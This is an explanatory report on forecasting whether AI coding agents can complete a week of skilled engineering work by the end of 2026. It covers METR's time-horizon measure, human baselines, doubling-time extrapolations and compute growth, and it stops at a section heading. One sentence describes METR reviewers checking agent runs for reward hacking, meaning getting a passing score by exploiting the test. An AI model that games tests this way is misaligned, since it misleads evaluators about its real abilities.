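# Forecasting whether AI coding agents can do a week of skilled engineering work by the end of 2026

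## What counts as a week of skilled engineering work, and how is it measured?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the code without a person at each step. Around the end of 2024, the best agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person somewhat under an hour. The forecast is that by the end of 2026 they will manage tasks that take a skilled engineer a working week, or about 40 hours.

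The forecast is too loosely worded for anyone to settle. How much work fits into forty hours depends on who is doing it, since someone who maintains a piece of software can fix in five minutes a fault that takes a newcomer more than an hour. The kind of job matters too, because a program can mark some results right or wrong, while others need a colleague's judgement, which may be disputed. The wording also leaves the success rate open, so an agent that finishes one such job in ten and an agent that finishes nine in ten can both "do" a week's work in some sense. Human help matters as well, because an engineer who looks in every hour to steer the agent has done part of the week's work herself.

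Much of the public argument about such forecasts uses terms from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's central measure, the time horizon. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to do it, and an agent's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The paper estimates that o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, has a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes, roughly one-sixtieth of a 40-hour working week.

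METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the same work, justifies using time as a scale of difficulty with the observation that agents often seemed to have the skill and knowledge for each step but to fail over a long series of steps. If so, a task's length is a fair stand-in for its difficulty. Time also has units that everyone understands, unlike a benchmark score.

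### From a pile of tasks to one number

METR starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks from which it estimates every horizon. The suite of March 2025, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources:

- 66 very short ones of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could place weak early models on the scale
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from 1 minute to 30 hours
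- 7 machine learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench, each set at eight hours

One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert one data format into another, and writing the script, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, if possible thirtyfold, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Each task comes with written instructions, any files the job needs and a program that scores the result, so every time horizon measured on this suite is for tasks that a program can score.

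Next, METR times people doing the tasks. For the longer tasks, it hires contractors who work in the same computing environment as the agents. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for success and speed. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 such attempts, called human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because one very slow person distorts it less and because it better predicts the agents' success.

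METR then tests the agents. It connects a language model to a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. In the simplest scaffold, the model issues one command at a time and sees the result before issuing the next, until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. It gets no human help during the run. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task; METR later used six runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every run must count as either a success or a failure, so when a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, the threshold is the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on them. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead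 of doing the task.

The last step is a curve. For each agent METR has a list of task lengths and, beside each, how often the agent succeeded. It fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to success against the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and *h* and β are estimated by the fit. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. METR weights each task in a family of *n* similar tasks by 1/√*n* so that large families don't dominate the fit.

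Horizons for other success rates can be read from the same curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, define the *q* horizon, for any success rate *q*, as the human time at which the agent's success curve passes through *q*. They also point out that release dates play no part in the fit, although METR's well-known chart shows horizons against release dates. METR works out each horizon from that agent's runs and only afterwards plots it by date, so the steady exponential growth on the chart is observed rather than built into the method.

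### A small example with invented data

In the invented example below, an agent makes eight attempts at each of five tasks, all from different families. The right-hand column gives the values of the logistic curve that best fits the numbers of successes.

| Human time for the task | Successes in 8 runs (invented) | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 73% |
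| 4 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 27% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 12% |

The curve crosses 50% at 4 hours, so this agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours. The slope β is about 0.51 per doubling of task length (with base-2 logarithms in the formula), so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 0.6. The odds are one to one at 4 hours and four to one at about 36 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. For a 40-hour task, a bit more than three doublings above 4 hours, the chance of success is about 16%. This agent would therefore sometimes finish a week-long task, but it would still be a long way from a one-week horizon.

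If the agent succeeded three times instead of two on the 16-hour task, its 50% horizon would rise from 4 hours to just under 5. A single run matters far less with 170 tasks than with five, but the precision of a strong agent's estimate depends on the number of tasks near or above its horizon, and long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to write and time. TH1 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The next suite, TH1.1, had 31, out of 228 tasks in all, as METR (2026) reported on its release in January. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too much of it for their scores to distinguish them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third suite, TH2, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon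 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update has tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones.

The procedure also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for the agents hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relation is close to a straight line. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This is a problem for comparing the models of 2023 with those of 2024. It matters less for forecasting a one-week agent, because o1's 39-minute horizon was already past the flat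 stretch, and the relation is straighter from there to the longest tasks in the suite.

### Whose forty hours?

The contractors are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended a university in the world's top 100. METR's own employees did the tasks that take only a few seconds, using a web page that timed them more exactly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that this is a tiny and biased sample, drawn from METR's peers. The sample is certainly small, since Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four attempts, not all of them successful. If the contractors are uniformly slow, say by a factor of two, then every task length and every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues say they trust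 the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model. But a forecast with a fixed bar of 40 hours and a fixed date depends on the level of the trend as well as its slope, so the objection matters here.

Some tasks have no usable human completion time, so their length has to be estimated. In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 of the 169 tasks, using looser trial runs from quality checks and the times on similar tasks. The share was larger in TH1.1, where Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so the missing times are probably concentrated among the longer tasks. A length of 20 or 30 hours, let alone a week, is much more likely to be an estimate than a measured time.

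METR calculates its timed task lengths from successful attempts only, which were 286 of the 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Excluding failures is defensible because the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task, and agents have no such motive. But it shortens the measured lengths, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues treated the contractors as another agent and fitted the same curve, the "human" 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, though contractors had up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. Still, a 40-hour horizon compares an agent only with the people who finished the tasks.

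The largest correction to the phrase "skilled engineer" is for whether the engineer already maintains the code, though the evidence comes from a very small experiment. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long the repository's maintainers and outside contractors needed to fix them. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still wasn't good enough to merge. Across the issues with both times, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. The agents' results matched those expected from the contractors' times, but did not fit the maintainers' times at all. For example, adding simple comments across ten files took a maintainer under five minutes, but the models never fully managed it in about 30 runs.

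METR's hours are those of a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week. Forty of those hours would equal somewhere between 2 and 8 hours for someone who knows the code. That range is too extreme to take literally, because it rests on four fixes that each took a maintainer 20 minutes or less. A freelancer who spends a whole week on one project also learns the code along the way, so the gap should narrow on longer tasks, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of how people read METR's chart, gives a more moderate estimate, that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer behind METR's task lengths. By either estimate, a "week" on METR's scale is much less work than a senior engineer does in a week on her own system.

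### What a one-week horizon would not mean

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, though people often take it for the time an agent can work by itself. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they look up less and often write in one attempt what a programmer would write in several. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might therefore finish a 40-hour task in an afternoon. An agent could also run for 40 hours without completing anything that would take a person more than twenty minutes.

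A long task also can't be made by adding up short ones. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. This definition excludes much of the work in a real week. An engineer might spend a full week clearing forty unrelated one-hour tickets, but an agent that cleared the same tickets would not have shown a horizon of more than one hour.

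The 50% success rate is harder to interpret. An agent with a 40-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of 40-hour jobs overall, but its chances can vary widely from one job to another. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes and found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, but retrying did not help on the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

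The curve also describes an average over the kinds of tasks METR uses. The same agent will have a different horizon in another field or on another type of task, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A "one-week horizon" therefore refers to tasks like those in METR's suite, measured by how long they take people like those in its human baseline.

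### Three readings of the forecast

Under METR's definitions, the week is forty hours of work for someone with little prior context, and the agent gets no human help between receiving the instructions and submitting its work. The success rate and the kind of work are still unspecified, and the forecast depends heavily on both.

The most generous reading is *a checkable week at 50%*. An agent passes if its 50% horizon on well-specified, automatically scored software tasks is 40 hours or more. People usually quote METR's chart in this form, and it is the easiest reading to forecast directly from a trend line. The claim is weak in one respect, because an employer would not keep a freelancer who failed to deliver on half of their assignments.

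*A checkable week at 80%* uses the same kind of task but requires the agent to succeed four times in five. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent that has just reached a week at 50% may have a horizon of only about one working day at 80%.

Another reading is *a week of an engineer's ordinary work*, which is probably what most people have in mind when they hear the forecast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how such work differs from a test. Tasks are connected to other tasks and involve other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the job was done well. The forty hours in this reading are those of someone who already knows the project. No task suite defines this reading, and no single curve gives its horizon. The nearest thing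 to a measurement is a company's record of its own work, such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that by October 2026 agents succeed on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. Those hours are estimates of human effort on real projects, so they are not interchangeable with METR's. An agent could pass both checkable versions of the forecast and still fail this one.

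## How fast did progress have to be to reach a week by the end of 2026?

On the most generous reading, the forecast requires a time horizon of 40 hours, or one week of checkable work, at a 50% success rate. The doubling time is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. If it stays constant, the longest doubling time that would reach 40 hours by the end of 2026 is the number of days left divided by the number of doublings between the current horizon and 40 hours.

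doublings needed = log2(40 hours / current horizon)

required doubling time = days left / doublings needed

A 40-hour week is about 62 times o1's 39-minute horizon. Six doublings would multiply that horizon by 64, so o1 was just under six doublings short of a week. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, which left 756 days until the end of 2026. Doublings therefore had to take at most 127 days on average, a little over four months. The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 and two Anthropic models, using the horizons that METR published with its TH1.1 suite in January 2026.

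| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Days left | Required doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 5.9 | 756 | 127 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.3 | 675 | 127 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3.5 | 511 | 147 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 2.9 | 402 | 138 days |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours and 17 minutes given earlier because METR's estimate for that model rose by 55% with the new suite. By August 2025 models were ahead of schedule, so the required doubling time had lengthened. By November they had lost a little of that lead, and it had shortened slightly.

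The last column is less precise than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true horizon was at the bottom of that range, each remaining doubling had to take 105 days or less, but if it was at the top, 234 days would have been enough, which is slower than METR's long-run trend. So a year before the deadline, the measurement of the best model was too imprecise to show whether the forecast still needed unusually fast progress.

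Completing a week of checkable work with 80% reliability required much faster progress. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which provides the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's data to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 7.3 doublings, or one every 92 days over the 675 days available.

### METR's doubling times

Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 5.3 doublings needed to reach a week would end in March 2028 if each took 207 days, in January 2027 if each took 131 days, and in June 2026 if each took 89 days. METR published all three doubling times, using overlapping sets of models, and they differ mainly in how far back the data go. The forecast therefore depended on whether the faster growth since 2024 was real.

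The 207-day doubling time comes from the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for 12 models that were at the frontier when they came out, then fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, the successor to o1, in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. To see how much the result depended on chance, they recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of their data, drawing task families first, then tasks, then individual runs. In 95% of the resamples, the doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days. Even with a doubling time of 166 days, the horizon would not reach one week until July 2027.

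Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They give the range as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction, but give an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. A week is two doublings short of a month, or 14 months at 207 days per doubling, so their central estimate implies a one-week horizon in spring 2028. This agrees with the calculation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

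They also estimated that if the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, models would probably reach a one-month horizon in 2027, perhaps as early as late 2026, and a one-week horizon some months earlier. They had little confidence in this forecast because it rested on seven models. None of their ranges accounted for a future change in the trend or a gap between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

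When METR re-estimated 14 models with TH1.1's enlarged task suite, the fast recent trend looked even faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR gave no interval for either the 109-day or the 89-day figure. Over the full period, the doubling time hardly changed, at 196.5 days compared with 195.8. For that trend, METR had to keep the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it had not tested them on the new tasks.

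The next table gives the date of a one-week horizon at 50% under each fit, starting from two different models.

| Period and suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, TH1 | 207 days (166–240) | March 2028 | July 2027 |
| Since 2023, TH1 | 165 days (129–211) | July 2027 | March 2027 |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | January 2027 | December 2026 |
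| Since 2024, TH1 | 109 days | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | June 2026 | August 2026 |

Reaching a week by the end of 2026 requires a doubling time of about 127 days. This is well outside the interval for the long trend and near the middle of the interval for TH1.1 since 2023. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that interval puts the week mark between September 2026 and the middle of 2027. Both fits since 2024 put it months before the deadline.

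The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but in its comparisons, this accounted for only a small share of the difference. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend. The new estimate of 131 days falls within the old interval of 129 to 211, but METR warns that this is weaker support than it seems. The interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might have given, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

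### Why the recent trend was faster and less certain

Fits to data since 2024 show faster growth because the models of 2024 and 2025 improved faster than their predecessors, not because a short window inherently makes growth look fast. A line through the whole period averages that faster growth with the slower years before it. If the pace really changed in 2024, the long fit is out of date and will keep predicting dates that are too late. Otherwise, the short fit extrapolates from a lucky run of models.

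These possibilities are hard to tell apart with the data, because the uncertainty of a slope grows quickly as the period shortens. If the models are evenly spaced in time and scatter equally around the line, going from 12 models over six years to seven models over two years makes the standard error of the slope about four times as large. Over the shorter period, one model that lands a little high or low tilts the line much more.

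Before publishing, Kwa and colleagues analyzed nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. The 2024 models alone gave about three months. They judged that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, and added TH1's very short tasks to lengthen the series. Anyone with access to METR's data at the end of 2024 would have had these two estimates, and the required doubling time of 127 days fell between them.

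METR's estimates for the same models also show different trends on its two suites. On TH1, the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 corresponds to a doubling every 126 days, and the improvement from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 to one every 102 days. On TH1.1, the corresponding figures are 89 and 188 days. So in the second half of 2025, progress sped up on TH1 but slowed to less than half its previous pace on TH1.1. Two points are too few for a good trend line, but the same noise also affects a fit to seven.

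The long trend is also weak because before 2023 it depends on three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Almost everything METR knows about them comes from tasks that take a person less than a minute. GPT-3 failed all the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR assigned GPT-2 a score of zero on them without running it because the model could not work with the scaffold. The slope across four of the six years therefore reflects the difference between picking out a shell script and doing small engineering jobs, which may be a poor guide to the step from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks.

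During 2024, frontier models rose on TH1 from about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in the spring to 39 minutes for o1 in December, crossing the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Part of that year's growth may therefore come from the scale, which would make the 89-day fit too optimistic about the longer tasks still ahead.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the acceleration was more than noise. In the 2025 paper, o3 lay above the long-run line by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006). *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) made a more direct check by fitting a trend only to frontier models released before February 2025 and comparing its predictions with later results. All eight later frontier models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted. The median was 3.6 times as long, or nearly two doublings above the trend.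 The paper adds that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed, but noise in a single model can't explain why all eight exceeded the trend. The eight models share a task suite, though, so they are not eight independent tests.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any single horizon, and a reanalysis by a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong supports this. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift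 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For distant targets, errors in the starting horizon matter little. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1's horizon doubles every 218 days and reaches one month after about 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, that would take another 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years.

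For a target two years away, an error in the starting horizon can matter more than an error in the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 131 days starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the one-week date by about ten weeks, while a 2.3-fold change in the starting horizon moves it by about five months. Counting failed human attempts would bring the date forward by seven to ten weeks, from January 2027 to before the deadline. So METR's confidence in its doubling time, which seems justified, helps less with this forecast than with forecasts for 2030.

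ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that cannot be tested with the public data. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short compared with the easy ones. That would also affect the slope, making progress look slower than it was.

### Would the doubling time itself change?

All the dates so far assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR defends this assumption mostly by arguing that the data don't justify a more complicated curve. An exponential fits the data from 2019 to 2025 very well with only two parameters (R² of at least 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit), while a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, both fit poorly. More flexible curves could fit at least as well, but with only 12 points the extra flexibility would mostly fit noise. The same is true of an S-shaped curve, which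 eventually levels off. METR points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to fit a more complicated curve, but it is not much evidence that growth will stay exponential, and Kwa and colleagues list reasons why the slope might change.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to doublings that get shorter. Their model starts in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9 months), a compromise between METR's long trend and the faster recent ones. Lifland puts a 45% chance on doublings staying the same length, 45% on each taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% on each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. These weights leave out any speedup from AI systems doing AI research, which is added separately in the model.

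Lifland and Jurkovic reason, in part, that a person who can manage a month-long project needs to learn little that is new for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may demand planning and record-keeping that the shorter job did not. If agents are similar, later doublings should be easier. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that agents may not be, since so far they have relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues add that an AI system that could do every task experts can do, however long, at a given success rate would have an infinite horizon at that rate. A horizon that reaches infinity on some date must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

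That logic is sound, but the bend could begin at tasks that take several years, leaving growth from one hour to forty unaffected. The empirical argument is that doubling times were already shorter in 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period, but a single speed-up in 2024, followed by steady growth at the new rate, would produce the same figures.

The effect of shrinking doublings on the date can be worked out. If the first doubling takes time *D* and each one after it takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

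D · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As *n* grows without limit, the total approaches ten times *D*. With a *D* of 4.5 months, the modelled horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The effect is smaller over the 5.3 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours, which take 4.3 times *D* instead of 5.3 times. A one-week horizon at 50% then arrives in October 2026, compared with February 2027 for constant doublings and August 2027 for doublings that lengthen by 10% each time.

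If the doubling time was already near four and a half months, whether it then stayed constant or shrank could decide whether agents reached a week by the end of 2026. With a first doubling of 207 days, they would reach a week only in the summer of 2027, even if doubling times shrank. The starting pace mattered more than whether doubling times shrank, at least over such a short period.

Lifland and Jurkovic say their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. In December 2025 they disclosed a programming error that had overstated the help from AI research assistance and moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. The calculation above does not use that part of the model. Later evidence gives some support to a rising pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its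 models at nearly twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, the main measure was an index of benchmark scores, not the time horizon.

The opposite view is that the fast trend was a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the release of TH1.1, attributes the burst to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budget. Once it takes up a sizable part, it can grow only as fast as the budget, and the post expects the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. The gains from the burst would remain, and two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would.

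Commenters on the post pointed to the 80% horizons as a sign that this had already begun. They read the chart of those horizons as showing stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid growth, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Until then, the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at about the same rate; in the 2025 paper, their doubling times were within three days of each other, at 204 and 207 days. Chance may have inflated the most recent 50% horizons, which would explain the gap. The post's author found this plausible but wanted to see more models first.

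A slowdown would have mattered for the forecast only if it came early. If the doubling time had risen from 89 to 207 days right after Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon would have reached a week (40 hours) in July 2027. If it had risen five months later, in late April 2026, the horizon would still have reached a week by the end of 2026. Both results assume that METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 was right.

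### The trend lines extended to forty hours

By October 2026 the series was long enough for Malo and colleagues to extend METR's trend lines to a work week. They fitted one line to frontier models since 2023 and another to those since 2019. Like METR, they left out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where the TH1.1 suite becomes unreliable. The recent line has a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. This is close to METR's 131 days, but both estimates use METR's measurements, so the agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

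The recent trend line reaches 40 hours at a 50% success rate around December 2026, and the longer one does in November 2027. They reach a work month in September 2027 and November 2028, respectively. The longer line takes 12 months to go from a week to a month, which implies a doubling time of just under six months, so the newer models had brought even the long-run doubling time well below 207 days. At an 80% success rate, the two lines reach a work month in September 2028 and August 2030. A week is about two doublings shorter than a month, so both lines would still reach a week of checkable work at 80% well after 2026.

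Malo and colleagues randomly resampled their set of models 10,000 times, refitted the line each time and recorded the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting dates. For the one-month horizon on the recent line, the range runs from April 2027 to February 2028. It accounts for chance in which models were sampled, but not for chance in which tasks METR chose or for any change in the trend, so the full uncertainty is wider. Malo and colleagues call the dates an extrapolation, not a forecast. The recent trend put the central date for a checkable week at 50% success in December 2026, so reaching it by the end of the year was about as likely as not.

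## What growth in computing power and research did the forecast depend on?

The extrapolations to December 2026 assume that the factors that lengthened horizons in 2024 and 2025 kept growing at about the same rate. METR's fits use only horizons and release dates, so they can't show whether one of those factors is about to run out. The central date is so close to the deadline that even a small slowdown would have made the forecast fail.

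The most obvious cause is training compute, the computation used to train a model. Developers increase it by buying more and better chips and running them for longer. Better algorithms have a similar effect, since halving the computation needed to reach a result helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

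Part of the training compute goes into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Inference compute is what a model uses when it runs. With more of it, an agent can reason longer before each command or make more attempts at a difficult bug. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that o1 and o3 had begun to use more inference compute. AI systems can also help with AI research, for example by writing code for experiments, which would speed up the search for better algorithms.

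### An example with round numbers

The forecast assumed that training compute grows fivefold a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power and benchmarks, estimates that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats this estimate as the best available. The threefold figure for algorithms is much less certain.

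Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or about 3.9 doublings. On METR's long trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days, which is 1.76 times a year, or 0.45 times per doubling of effective compute. If the horizon instead doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year, or 0.77 times per doubling of effective compute.

If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would double 2.9 times a year instead of 3.9. The table shows when agents would reach a one-week horizon at 50% if the two ratios stay the same. The dates count from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, as if the slowdown had begun then. In the last column, algorithmic progress also slows in proportion to compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. These figures are all calculated from assumed growth rates.

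| Horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute 2.5x, algorithms still 3x | Compute 2.5x, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (long trend) | every 207 days, March 2028 | every 278 days, March 2029 | every 364 days, June 2030 |
| 0.77 (four-month trend) | every 122 days, December 2026 | every 164 days, July 2027 | every 214 days, April 2028 |

The forecast needed roughly the four-month trend, and on that trend the slowdown costs at least seven months.

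The weak point of the calculation is that it treats the ratio as a constant. The ratio is one growth rate divided by another, over a period when both happened to be steady. If compute and algorithms grew at 5x and 3x throughout, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.77 when the trend sped up in 2024, so the assumption had already failed before anyone used it to forecast 2026.

### Would a slowdown in compute have come in time to matter?

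Whitfill and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a constant ratio. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute *C* and an algorithmic multiplier *A*, and their argument implies a power law:

horizon ∝ (A · C)^γ

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own. They also get harder to improve as the easy ideas run out. If researchers fall behind, plenty of easy ideas remain and progress picks up, but if they get ahead, ideas become scarce and it slows. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at a fixed fraction *r* of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, then

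growth rate of the horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g

Halving *g* therefore halves the horizon's growth rate. The model leaves out researchers' labour, but when Whitfill and colleagues add it, using figures for OpenAI, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

The test of the power law compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the relation between compute and horizon was close to a straight line across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. Correcting for models that had too much or too little training data for their size raised this to 95%. The slope γ was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as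 long.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models' horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens somewhat at the top, which would mean each further doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by less.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% is delayed from 2029 to 2033, and a one-month horizon at 80% arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts. A one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by two years, or by seven if the flattening is real. The delays are long because the model starts from METR's seven-month doubling trend, which reaches a one-week horizon only around 2028, when spending growth slows. A four-month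 trend reaches it before the slowdown. Continued growth in training compute was therefore one of the safer assumptions behind a forecast for the end of 2026, at least if OpenAI could carry out its plans.

The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes estimates by Epoch AI that the combined peak speed of all AI chips ever sold, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, the share of the world's chips they need grows 1.5- to 1.9-fold a year. Developers can sustain that for a while by concentrating chips in fewer places or running them for longer, but not for many years.

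### How fast did algorithms improve?

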